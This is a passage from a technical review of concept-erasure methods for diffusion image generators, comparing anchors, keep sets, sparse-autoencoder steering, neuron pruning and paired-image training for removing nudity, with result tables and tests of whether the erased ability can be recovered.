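Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the anchor alone, but only for one object. When they erased "church" from FLUX with "factory" as the anchor, a classifier still recognised 12% of the churches. When they built the anchor from both "tower" and "factory", it recognised 3%, and the loss on other classes fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points, so the richer anchor improved both removal and preservation. Their wider comparison included the method from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which left the ten erased objects recognisable 9.6% of the time and lost 5.6 points on other classes. It preserved other classes much better than ESD, which lost 19.5 points, but less well than double projections. These methods differ in too many ways for the comparison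 to show much about anchors.

Nudity has no obvious sibling to use as an anchor. "A clothed person" shares the body with nudity and differs mainly in what the edit should change, but it may be some distance away. "A person in swimwear" is closer, so the edit should do less harm to other concepts. But the model would then produce a bikini picture when asked for a nude, perhaps in the same sexual pose. That would meet a specification based on bare body parts but not one based on sexual content. An anchor built from several safe concepts, such as "person", "dress" and "studio", might be a reasonable compromise, though the church experiment is weak evidence for it.

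### Is it better to avoid damage than to repair it?

In 2026, proponents of compensation-free unlearning argued that repairing the damage after an edit is not enough, because content outside the repaired set is still degraded. They argued that the erasure should be narrow enough to need no repair. This argument does not quite fit UCE, which computes the erasure and the protection together, though its preservation term serves as a repair.

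The two-dimensional example supports them and suggests that a repair can itself add damage. The test with 100 celebrities, where UCE's score on everyday captions fell by half, also supports them. The objection applies to null-space methods too, because they also depend on a list, and in the example they give the same matrix.

Keep sets did better in the other experiments. SPEED used the same 100 celebrities as its keep set and left the score on everyday captions, which were not in the set, almost unchanged. With 500 artists on UCE's list, 100 unlisted artists were almost unaffected. A good keep set can therefore protect content outside it, at least when that content resembles its members or is far from the target.

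Concepts close to nudity, such as breastfeeding, childbirth, life drawing and clinical photographs, fit neither description very well. They don't have much in common with one another, so listing three of them may do little to protect the fourth. An experiment could check this by leaving each one off the keep set in turn and measuring how much the generator's pictures of it change.

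## Can sparse features single out the concept?

A keep set protects only the content that someone thought to list. Another way to spare breastfeeding or life drawing is to find the part of the model's activations that represents only the target, and edit just that part. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several concepts, so researchers have turned to the features of sparse autoencoders.

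### How an autoencoder finds features

To get training data, a researcher runs the generator on many prompts and records the output of one cross-attention block at every denoising step. The block outputs one vector for each region of the image, and each vector $x$ serves as a training example. The autoencoder computes

$$v=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b'\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

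The first matrix turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The list $z$ keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in $v$. The second matrix holds a direction for each feature, and adding up the active directions gives $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, with a small extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used 16 features for every number in $x$ and kept 32 features active at a time.

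The earlier example of three concepts in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why this can work. Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for each of the three directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation (1, 0), the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU leaves only the first feature active and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. If the first two concepts appear together, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The right two features are then active, but at 0.5 each, which is half their proper strength, and the third is zero.

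This training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, without reference to concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) points out that correlated properties may end up sharing a feature because this uses fewer features. For example, if most nudes in the training data are women, training may favor a single feature for "nude woman" over separate features for "nude" and "woman".

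### Which features belong to nudity?

A trained autoencoder has thousands of unlabelled features. To find the relevant ones, the researcher runs the generator on prompts with the target and on prompts without it, and gives each feature $f$ a relevance score:

$$S(f)=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}(f)}{\sum_g\mu_{\text{target}}(g)}-\frac{\mu_{\text{other}}(f)}{\sum_g\mu_{\text{other}}(g)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's average activation, and the sums run over all features. The score is therefore the feature's share of total activation on target prompts minus its share on the other prompts.

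Suppose feature A has a share of 0.30 on prompts for nudity and 0.05 on the others (invented numbers). Its score is the difference, 0.25. Feature B, which perhaps responds to bare skin, has shares of 0.18 and 0.15, so it scores 0.03. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ignores every feature that scores below one fifth of the top score. The cutoff here is 0.05, so the edit would suppress A and leave B alone. Real scores are much smaller because the activation is spread over so many features. In one ordinary autoencoder, the top score for "flowers" was 0.017.

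The result depends on the comparison prompts. If they describe landscapes, feature B's share on them might be 0.02. Its score would then be 0.16, and the edit would suppress bare skin in general, including shirtless men and swimwear. Xiahou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by pairing each prompt for nudity with a similar prompt that leaves the nudity out. But the score only measures how often a feature appears with the target, so it can't show whether the feature is also used for a rare concept that neither set of prompts mentions.

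### Turning features down during generation

Cywiński and Deja used this kind of score in *SAeUron* (2025) to remove concepts while the generator runs. When the activation $z$ of a selected feature rises above its usual average, SAeUron replaces it with

$$z'=\gamma\,\mu_{\text{target}}\,z,\qquad \gamma<0,$$

and the decoder's reconstruction takes the place of the block's original activation. If $z$ is 2, the average on target prompts is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −20, the new value is −20. SAeUron doesn't just switch the feature off, then. It pushes the activation a long way in the opposite direction, much as ESD reverses a prompt's contribution to the predicted noise.

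Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers, from the same year, intervenes earlier, applying its autoencoder to the text encoder's embeddings before cross-attention. This should deal with nudity that comes from the prompt, but presumably not with nudity that the U-Net adds by itself. Cassano and colleagues make a similar objection in the SAEmnesia paper, though they were promoting a rival method.

As with other steering, users who have the weights can switch these methods off. The autoencoder also slows image generation, though estimates of how much differ widely. Cassano and colleagues measured 3.64 seconds per image with SAeUron and 3.55 without it, an increase of 2.6%. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs one to four steps, Xiahou and colleagues measured an increase of 73%, from 0.68 to 1.19 seconds. SDXL-Turbo's shorter generation time explains only part of the larger percentage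 increase, because the added time was also more than five times as long. At $4 an hour for a GPU, an extra half second per image costs about $560 per million images. In Xiahou and colleagues' test, two steering methods without an autoencoder, SAFREE and TraSCE, added 14% and 126%.

### One feature per concept

An ordinary autoencoder often splits a concept among many features. SAEmnesia tries to prevent this with labels. It assigns each concept the feature that already scores highest for it, then continues training with an extra loss that rewards this feature for activating whenever the concept is present. For "flowers", the top score rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

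A concentrated concept is easier to remove. SAeUron requires tuning both the number of features and the multiplier $\gamma$, which can mean trying 210 combinations for one concept. SAEmnesia requires tuning only the multiplier, which takes seven trials. It also did better on UnlearnCanvas, a test with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. After SAEmnesia erased an object, a classifier failed to recognise it in 95% of images meant to show it, compared with 87% for SAeUron. The classifier still recognised the other objects in 91% of their images, compared with 86% for SAeUron.

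For nudity, Cassano and colleagues trained autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted exposed body parts in images for the I2P prompts. The third and fourth columns here regroup their counts:

| Method | Features steered | Women's breasts, genitals and buttocks | Armpits, bellies and feet | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 320 | 381 | 743 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
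| SAEmnesia | 1 | 16 | 29 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The total also includes men's chests. SAEmnesia removed 94% of the detections with a single feature, but SAeUron removed more with its 205. Adding a second feature reduced SAEmnesia's detections to nine. Cassano and colleagues used two because the training data contained only two prompts about nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman", alongside 30,000 ordinary captions. They suggest this imbalance made it harder to gather the concept into one feature.

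The table has little information about what else changed, and most of the detections that disappeared were not of intimate parts. The general quality scores were close to the unedited model's, but the paper gives identical scores for the one-feature and two-feature versions. The two-feature version uses a multiplier of −600 instead of −49, so identical scores would be surprising unless neither feature activates on ordinary captions. Perhaps only one version was measured.

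SAEmnesia also shows how much a feature depends on its training data. When Cassano and colleagues trained the autoencoder on half of the artistic styles and tried to erase the others, they succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 97% when they trained it on all of them. This suggests that an autoencoder trained on "naked man" and "naked woman" might represent life classes or childbirth poorly. It might therefore suppress them by accident, or miss pornography that looks unlike its training examples.

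Similar concepts can still share features. In SAeUron, the most active feature for cats was also the most active for dogs at ten of the denoising steps. The main version of SAEmnesia had the same overlap, because its loss separates objects from styles but not one object from another. Erasing nine objects together reduced its average score for preserving everything else to 61%.

### Training the features apart

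SAEParate, the method of Kim and colleagues, tackles shared features directly. For each image, it averages the feature activations over all regions, giving more weight to the regions that attend to the concept's words. It scales the result to length 1 and calls it $u$. For two images $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, training reduces

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)},$$

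where $k$ runs over all the other images in the batch and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Suppose there are only two other images, one of the same concept with a similarity of 0.9 and one of a different concept with a similarity of 0.7. With $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.13. If the second similarity falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.0003. Training can therefore reduce the loss by giving neighbouring concepts different patterns of features. SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder, since a single layer had trouble separating the concepts this cleanly.

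The features selected for different objects stopped overlapping in the group that Kim and colleagues examined. The autoencoder became somewhat less accurate, leaving 22% of the variation in the activations unexplained, up from 17%.

The experiment most relevant to pornography tests whether a model can lose a combination, such as dogs drawn in a cartoon style, and still draw cartoon flowers and dogs in ink. SAEParate removed 94% of the target combinations, against 63% for SAeUron, and raised the score for keeping the style from 17% to 93%. Removing a model's ability to put a real person's face on a nude body, while keeping clothed likenesses and nudes in art, is a task of the same form. However, the experiment covered only objects and painting styles, and the training included labelled examples of every combination to be erased.

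Kim and colleagues also tried to separate male from female nudity. They labelled "naked woman" and "naked man" as two concepts, erased one at a time, and counted exposed breasts and genitals with NudeNet:

| Concept erased | Method | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited | 340 | 14 |
| Naked woman | SAeUron | 253 | 19 |
| Naked woman | SAEParate | 89 | 14 |
| Naked man | SAeUron | 242 | 15 |
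| Naked man | SAEParate | 266 | 0 |

SAeUron barely distinguishes "naked man" from "naked woman". Erasing "naked man" leaves male nudity unchanged and removes 29% of the female detections. SAEParate does much better, but its reported 100% success for men is based on only 14 detections, and it still removes 22% of the female ones. When it erases "naked woman", 89 female detections remain, so it separates the two concepts better but removes nudity far less effectively than SAeUron or SAEmnesia did when they treated nudity as one concept. The size of that gap is uncertain because the set-ups differ.

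Kim and colleagues acknowledge that splitting and absorption remain problems. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For instance, a nudity feature might not activate on pictures of nude bathers because a separate feature for bathing scenes has absorbed them, so suppressing the nudity feature would miss those pictures.

### Training the correction into the weights

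Concept Acupuncturist uses the autoencoder to work out a correction, trains the generator to make that correction itself, and then discards the autoencoder. For their main tests on SDXL-Turbo, Xiahou and colleagues used four published autoencoders, each attached to a different cross-attention block. One of these blocks mainly controls composition, and another mainly controls colour and style.

The method first computes the relevance score for every feature in all four blocks and picks the block with the highest score. It picked the composition block for nudity, churches and parachutes, and the block for colour and style for Van Gogh. In preliminary tests, suppressing a single feature in the composition block, number 4913, removed nudity from the example images. Suppressing each of the five most active features for "church" on its own did not remove churches.

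The automatic selection chose two features for nudity, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. Xiahou and colleagues suspect that a church needs more features because it has several visible parts, such as spires and walls. The selection chose the same two nudity features in SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, so the finding isn't limited to one model, but the two models are closely related and were used with the same autoencoders.

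Next, the method runs prompts containing the target and records what enters the chosen block. It multiplies the top feature by a negative factor $a$, which is −8 for nudity. The factor for each other selected feature is proportional to its score, so a feature with half the top score is multiplied by −4. The method then decodes the altered features into a new update and adds it to the block's input to get the output $y$ that the block should have produced.

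The last step trains the block on these pairs, and on untouched pairs from prompts without the target:

$$\text{loss}=\|f(x_{\text{target}})-y\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(x_{\text{other}})-f_0(x_{\text{other}})\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the block being trained and $f_0$ is the original block. Each term is an average over many pairs. The second term is in effect a keep set, so the method doesn't rely on the features alone to protect other content.

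The pairs are stored in advance, so training never runs the whole generator. Building them from 50 prompts took 14 seconds. Training took 11 minutes, compared with 21 when each step started from the prompt, and lower-precision arithmetic cut the 11 minutes to just over two. The edited model takes no longer than the original to generate an image. However, the edit is less local than "one feature" suggests, because the block it changes contains 13.6% of the U-Net's parameters.

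Xiahou and colleagues compared their method with four others on SDXL-Turbo. Removal is the share of images in which a classifier doesn't find the target, and damage is the FID between images from before and after the nudity edit, for prompts that don't mention nudity:

| Four-step SDXL-Turbo | Nudity removed, % | Churches removed, % | Parachutes removed, % | Damage from nudity edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
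| Unedited | 11.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | – |
| ESD | 25.1 | 3.6 | 82.8 | 59.8 |
| UCE | 30.6 | 7.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| SAeUron | 24.8 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 34.6 |
| ConceptPrune | 71.2 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 45.8 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 97.6 | 70.4 | 46.0 | 39.1 |

The result for nudity is far better than those of the other methods, with moderate damage to other images. SAeUron and UCE disturb other images slightly less, but they leave most of the nudity. Parachutes were harder to remove, and fragments of cloth often remained. ESD's high figure for parachutes is misleading because its images had become dense, abstract and cartoonish.

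The advantage partly reflects the choice of generator, because the older methods were designed for models that take many steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD removed 77% of the nudity, UCE 81% and Concept Acupuncturist 96%, and all three did similar damage. SAeUron removed 100%, but its damage score was about three times as high as any other method's. In the SAEmnesia paper, SAeUron left ordinary images on the same generator almost as good as before. The two papers calculate FID differently, but the difference in damage is large enough to suggest that Xiahou and colleagues ran SAeUron at far too strong a setting.

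Erasures of two concepts are easy to combine when the concepts are in different blocks. Copying the edited blocks for nudity and Van Gogh into one model kept both erasures at full strength, though damage to other images rose. Churches and parachutes share a block, and erasing both lowered the removal rate for churches from 80% to 64%.

The method sometimes removes the whole person from a picture. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this to strong suppression and to the lack of an anchor, such as "clothed", to specify what should replace the nudity. Ordinary prompts still produce people. The edited model also still produces sexually suggestive pictures, because the target was nudity rather than sexual content. Feature 4913 therefore seems closer to a specification based on bare body parts than to one based on sexual acts and poses. How it responds to a nursing mother or a life class matters a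 great deal for choosing between these specifications, but the damage score doesn't measure this because it covers only prompts without nudity.

### Finding a concept is easier than removing it

Three of SAEmnesia's developers later examined the side effects of steering in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which compared activations before and after the edit. With a typical multiplier, about 28% of the edited values fell outside the original range for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. Some vectors were ten times their usual length. The later layers never received such input in training, so there is no reason to expect them to produce sensible pictures.

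A vision-language model found visible artefacts, such as large grey patches, in 57% of SAeUron's images and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% of the unedited model's. On a smaller sample, most of the 18 human judges saw artefacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's images, while the vision-language model found them in 40%. These tests covered objects, not nudity, in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on stylised pictures.

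The features did locate the objects well, so the same team used them only as detectors. Their alternative marks the regions where the target's features are active, adds a margin around them, and replaces the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same image. Artefacts appeared in 16% of images, compared with 57% for SAeUron, while removal fell only from 87% to 85%. Without the margin, removal was 49%, so information about an object is also present just outside the regions where its features are active.

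For nudity, the replacement left 21 detections, about the same as SAeUron's 18. But the method suits a horse in a field better than a nude. The horse's regions can take on the activations of the grass around it. In a nude, most of the person has to be replaced, and the rest of the picture may contain nothing that could serve as a clothed body. The same problem may also explain why, in the results for objects, 31% of images still had artefacts after "human" was erased.

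Concept Acupuncturist takes its corrections from the same kind of strong negative multiplier, so its training targets may have the same fault. Also training the block on ordinary pairs might reduce the problem. Xiahou and colleagues report that factors more negative than −10 visibly harm the images.

### Pruning neurons instead

ConceptPrune (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) needs no autoencoder. It scores the neurons in the U-Net's feed-forward layers by how much they matter for generating the target concept, then sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones to zero. This changes only 0.25% of the U-Net's parameters.

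If neurons serve several concepts, pruning them should do more collateral damage than suppressing features, but the evidence from Xiahou and colleagues is mixed. On SDXL-Turbo, ConceptPrune did slightly less damage than Concept Acupuncturist in one-step generation and somewhat more in four-step generation. On SDXL, ConceptPrune removed all nudity, but its damage score was 259, compared with 46 for Concept Acupuncturist, so it may have ruined many of the images.

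ConceptPrune was better than Concept Acupuncturist at keeping nudity out when prompts were indirect. On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, ConceptPrune reduced the share of images with nudity from 13.3% to 0.8%, while Concept Acupuncturist reduced it to 3.3%. On 1,000 prompts designed to bring nudity back, ConceptPrune reduced it from 42% to 6.3%, and Concept Acupuncturist to 16.6%. The neurons that ConceptPrune removes apparently contribute to nudity under more wordings than the features that Concept Acupuncturist corrects. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using features, because Concept Acupuncturist also trains on content it should keep, and ConceptPrune does no training.

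### Scores from inside the model

Classifiers make mistakes about finished images, so Xiahou and colleagues also propose two scores based on features. The Feature Overlap Score uses an autoencoder to list the 20 most active features before and after an edit. If $r_{\text{target}}$ is the share of the list that stays the same for target prompts, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the share for other prompts, then

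$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_{\text{target}})+r_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

If 2 of the 20 features remain for nudity and 18 remain for other prompts, the score is 0.9. An unedited model scores 0.5, as does one whose features have all changed. The second measure, the Feature Activation Correlation Score, has the same form but replaces the shares with the cosine similarity between average activations, so it also reflects how strongly each feature responds.

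| Nudity erased from SDXL-Turbo | Feature Overlap | Feature Activation Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Acupuncturist | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| UCE | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.58 | 0.55 |

ConceptPrune scores poorly because many of the top features for other prompts changed too, which fits the idea that its neurons serve several functions. But Concept Acupuncturist has an unfair advantage, as Xiahou and colleagues admit. They trained the block to change particular features and then measured whether those features had changed, using the same kind of autoencoder in the same block. A method that removes nudity through other layers could succeed completely and still score little more than 0.5.

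The scores can also be high when the images are bad. For parachutes, ESD scored 0.93 and 0.97, about as well as Concept Acupuncturist, even though ESD's images were the distorted, cartoonish ones.

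## Does breaking the link with words remove the visual knowledge?

An edited generator that draws a clothed person for the prompt "nudity" may have lost the ability to draw naked bodies, or it may have kept that ability and lost only its connection with the word. The pictures look the same in both cases. The difference matters most once a developer has published the weights, because users can then try other wordings or use inputs other than text.

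### Avoiding a concept or losing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call breaking the link with words "avoidance" and removing the visual knowledge "destruction". They point out that a sensible picture without the target proves little about whether the knowledge is gone, since a generator also draws something sensible for a random string of letters.

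If an edit has only redirected the prompt, some other input should still produce the concept. If the model can no longer draw the concept, the prompt may still pull the image towards it, but generation should end at the nearest thing the model can draw, so the replacements should look alike. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased concepts gradually, tracked how the images changed, and found this pattern for gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely. With task vectors, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the target more often, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. ESD's replacements varied much more.

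They also tested *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which works in two stages. The first searches repeatedly for inputs that still produce the target. The second uses one round of fine-tuning to erase everything the search found, with an anchor concept to limit damage to other concepts. Karthik Nandakumar, one of its developers, explains in MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* that the method needs this search because cutting some links between text and images leaves many other embeddings that lead to the same images.

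The tests covered ten kinds of object and three artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognised the concept:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched text embeddings | Weak visual hint | Strong visual hint | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4 | 71 | 43 | 62 | 75 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 4 | 66 | 38 | 55 | 71 |
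| ESD, other layers | 1 | 32 | 33 | 37 | 70 |
| Task vector | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| STEREO | 0 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 53 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 52 |

The six methods barely differ on ordinary prompts, but they do differ on the other tests. The concept often came back after UCE or ESD, so these methods had mostly suppressed it. Gradient ascent came closest to removing the visual knowledge, but it also damaged unrelated concepts the most. STEREO did nearly as much damage, and *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also found that STEREO trades image quality for robustness.

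STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resisted searched embeddings well, but a strong visual hint brought the concept back in 21% of images, compared with 78% for the unedited model. A single kind of test can therefore make an edit look more complete than it is. For churches, a test that was weaker on average sometimes recovered the concept where searched inputs had failed.

The evidence is also lopsided because the model has probably kept a concept that comes back, but when a concept doesn't come back, either the model has lost it or nobody has tried the right input.

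### Nudity without a prompt

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues left out nudity, but *VisualErase* covers it. It reports six tests that search for other wordings or embeddings, and a seventh that uses no text. It counts a picture as nude only if a viewer could recognise bare female breasts, genitals, an anus or buttocks. The table gives the percentage of cases with nudity. The last column repeats the test without text, using NudeNet to detect nudity.

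| Method | Ordinary prompts | Highest of six text tests | Without text | Without text, by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.6 | 70.5 | 42.4 | 100 |
| ESD | 2.5 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 86.4 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 14.8 | 41.5 | 97.5 |
| MACE | 0.0 | 17.6 | 43.2 | 93.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 92.4 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 73.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.5 |

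The contrast between tests with and without text is clearest for STEREO and SalUn, which edits only the weights that matter most for the target. Both withstood nearly every test with text, but without text they produced nudity about as often as the unedited model. Their rates were slightly higher than its 42.4%, but the difference is between 56 and 50 cases out of 118, which could easily be chance.

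Finding no difference from the unedited model is still informative, because an edit that removed even half of the ability to draw nudes should have lowered the rate without text to well below 40%. None of the six older methods, including those that train layers outside cross-attention, lowered it that far.

These tests are imperfect measures of what a model can draw. One of the six text tests found nudity in 3.5% of the unedited model's cases and 49.3% of AdvUnlearn's, though an edit meant to remove nudity is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing it. The result probably depends on how well a test suits each model. The group behind VisualErase also devised the test without text, so an independent repetition would be useful.

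### How VisualErase works

VisualErase shows the model pictures of nudity together with pictures of what it should draw instead.

The developers made the pairs from 109 pictures of nude people. NudeNet located the exposed areas, and an image editor based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 painted opaque clothing over them. The developers then restored every pixel outside the edited area from the original picture, so the two pictures in each pair show the same person in the same pose and room and differ only where the clothes are.

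**Deriving the target.** The autoencoder turns the two pictures into latents, $z_{\text{nude}}$ and $z_{\text{clothed}}$. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the first:

$$z_t=\alpha_t z_{\text{nude}}+\sigma_t\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at step $t$. Any noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies a finished picture, $(z_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. The developers ask which prediction would make that picture the clothed one. Solving for it gives

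$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{clothed}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{nude}}-z_{\text{clothed}}).$$

Substituting the definition of $z_t$ into the first form gives the second, which shows why the pair isolates the clothing. Where the two latents agree, the bracket is zero and the target is the added noise, as in ordinary training, so the model has to learn something new only where the clothes go.

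Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the nude picture and 0.2 in the clothed one. If the added noise is 0.5, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.6, the noisy value is 0.94 and the target is 1.3. A model that predicts 1.3 and removes that much noise ends at (0.94 − 0.78)/0.8 = 0.2, the clothed value. In an almost fully noised latent, with $\alpha_t=0.1$, the target would be 0.56, close to the added noise of 0.5. The correction is therefore small in the early steps, which set the composition, and larger in the later ones.

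Unlike ESD's target, which depends on how the original model responds to a word, this one depends only on the pictures, so any associations between the word "nudity" and women or bedrooms don't affect it.

At each training update, the model makes two predictions for the same noisy picture, one with the original prompt and one with an empty prompt. Training moves both towards the same target. Without the second prediction, the model could keep drawing nudes when the prompt is missing.

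The clothed pictures also serve as a keep set. Training adds noise to these pictures and keeps the edited model's predictions on them close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

To erase nudity, the developers changed only a tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, choosing those with the largest average influence on the erasure loss. They trained the model for 5,000 updates.

### What each part contributes

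The developers tested the parts separately on Van Gogh's style, using the test without text. FID compares pictures for everyday captions with real photographs:

| Version | Van Gogh without text, % | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76 | 14.0 |
| Training with the prompt only | 66 | 16.0 |
| Training with the empty prompt only | 2 | 25.3 |
| Both | 0 | 22.0 |
| Both, with retention | 0 | 14.7 |

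Training only with the prompt has almost no effect on the test without text, even though the model sees the same pairs, so the pictures alone are not enough to remove the visual knowledge rather than suppress it. Nearly all of the gain comes from training with the empty prompt. This also causes most of the damage, presumably because classifier-free guidance uses the prediction without a prompt for every picture. Retention repairs most of that damage without bringing the style back.

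The choice of layers also matters. When the developers trained only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which UCE edits, 46% of the cases still showed Van Gogh's style without text. The share was 2% when they trained all of cross-attention and zero when they trained self-attention. This supports the suspicion that editing the words' keys and values leaves most of the visual ability in place.

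Nudity was harder to remove than Van Gogh's style. Training all the attention layers, which was enough to remove the style, left nudity in 6.8% of cases without text. Training everything outside cross-attention left it in 0.8%, or one case, but raised FID from the unedited model's 14.0 to 16.7. Restricting the same training to a tenth of those weights left no cases and raised FID only to 15.5. The CLIP score stayed at 26.6, so the pictures matched everyday captions as well as before.

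### Has VisualErase removed the ability to draw nudes?

VisualErase did far better than the older methods on the test without text, whichever judge counted the nudity. The size of its advantage is less certain. The main judge combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, the vision-language model also used in the tests of TEA. On 83 labelled pictures, it found 15 of 19 nudes and raised no false alarms, but the developers had used those same pictures to set its thresholds. A true rate of two or three per cent could also produce zero cases out of 118.

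When NudeNet is the only detector used, some of the ranking changes. On one of the text tests, VisualErase scores 30.5%, worse than STEREO (25.4%), AdvUnlearn (23.2%) and SalUn (13.4%). The developers attribute this to NudeNet's false alarms and show examples such as men's torsos, armour and puppets.

In their examples, VisualErase sometimes draws clothes over the exposed areas, but at other times it draws a patch of blur, like the ones censors add, and no clothing. The model generates this blur itself, although none of the training pairs was meant to contain any. The main judge counts such a picture as a success because no one can recognise the anatomy, but a developer who wants a usable picture of a clothed person would probably count it as a failure.

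The celebrity results are similar. VisualErase learned to replace Taylor Swift's face from 50 pairs in which only the face differed, while the pose, expression and lighting stayed close to the original. A detector's rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Highest of six text tests | Without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 38 | 98 | 96 | 13.0 |
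| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 94 | 18.3 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 8 | 6 | 13.8 |

The detector recognised her in eight pictures from the text tests, but the developers looked at all eight and found no resemblance. The quality scores come from everyday captions, so they don't show whether the generator can still produce other celebrities' faces.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether the model has lost its visual knowledge of nudity. To put clothes on a noisy picture of a nude, the network has to respond to the nudity in it, so some of that knowledge presumably remains. VisualErase may have replaced suppression triggered by words with suppression triggered by the emerging image. It also trained on the empty prompt, which is close to the decisive test's condition. None of the seven tests retrains the edited model, which would be another way to check whether the knowledge remains.

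The method's own developers produced all these results on one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Newer generators don't predict noise, so the target would have to be rederived for them.

### Why a pair is better than a pile

One way to use images is to train the model not to draw anything like a few hundred explicit ones. Suppose that 180 of 200 such pictures show women and 150 show bedrooms (invented numbers). The model could reduce its loss by avoiding nudity, women or bedrooms, and nothing in the pictures shows which of these the developer meant. If each explicit picture is paired with a non-explicit version of the same scene, the woman and the bedroom appear in both, so avoiding them doesn't reduce the loss.

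*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) makes this argument and also shows that the pairs must be built carefully. Replacing an unsafe word in the prompt with a safe one often changed unrelated parts of the picture, so the method instead makes the safe picture from the unsafe one, as CePU does for few-step models, but steers away from a word such as "naked". VisualErase's developers had the same problem when they asked a commercial generator for pictures that matched four scene descriptions. The pictures looked good, but the poses, objects and viewpoints had changed.

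Co-Erasing, one method tested in *Beyond Text Prompts*, adds unpaired pictures of the target to text-based erasure. After it erased guns, its retention score for cameras was 40%, compared with 93% for the unedited model and 68% for ESD, which uses no pictures. A hand holding a camera looks somewhat like a hand holding a gun, which could explain the loss.

But the same paper's own method, TICoE, also uses unpaired pictures and kept cameras at 92%. It starts with prompts that a language model writes as variations on the target's name. In each training step it mixes their embeddings,

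$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

with random weights. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the mixture always lies between real descriptions of the concept. The method also takes one of 200 pictures that the unedited model drew for "a photo of nudity". It adds noise to the picture's latent and passes copies at three sizes through a small extra network, so that training sees coarse and fine features together. The loss is then ESD's.

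TICoE lowered the rate of nudity on ordinary prompts to 8%, compared with 37% for ESD and 18% for Co-Erasing. On two tests with prompts found by search, it still produced nudity in 42% and 40% of cases. These figures include feet, armpits and bellies, so they can't be compared with VisualErase's.

TICoE is meant to keep harmless scenes that resemble the target, such as yoga and showering when the target is nudity. The evidence for those two scenes is a set of example pictures. Retention was scored only when the target was guns or tench (a fish), using neighbours such as phones, umbrellas and goldfish. A method that can separate cameras from guns may still fail on a shower scene, where the person may be as naked as in the pictures it trains against.

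### Sixteen directions for "sexual"

Pairs can also guide a model during generation. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the single text Safe Latent Diffusion uses for all unsafe content is too coarse for precise removal.

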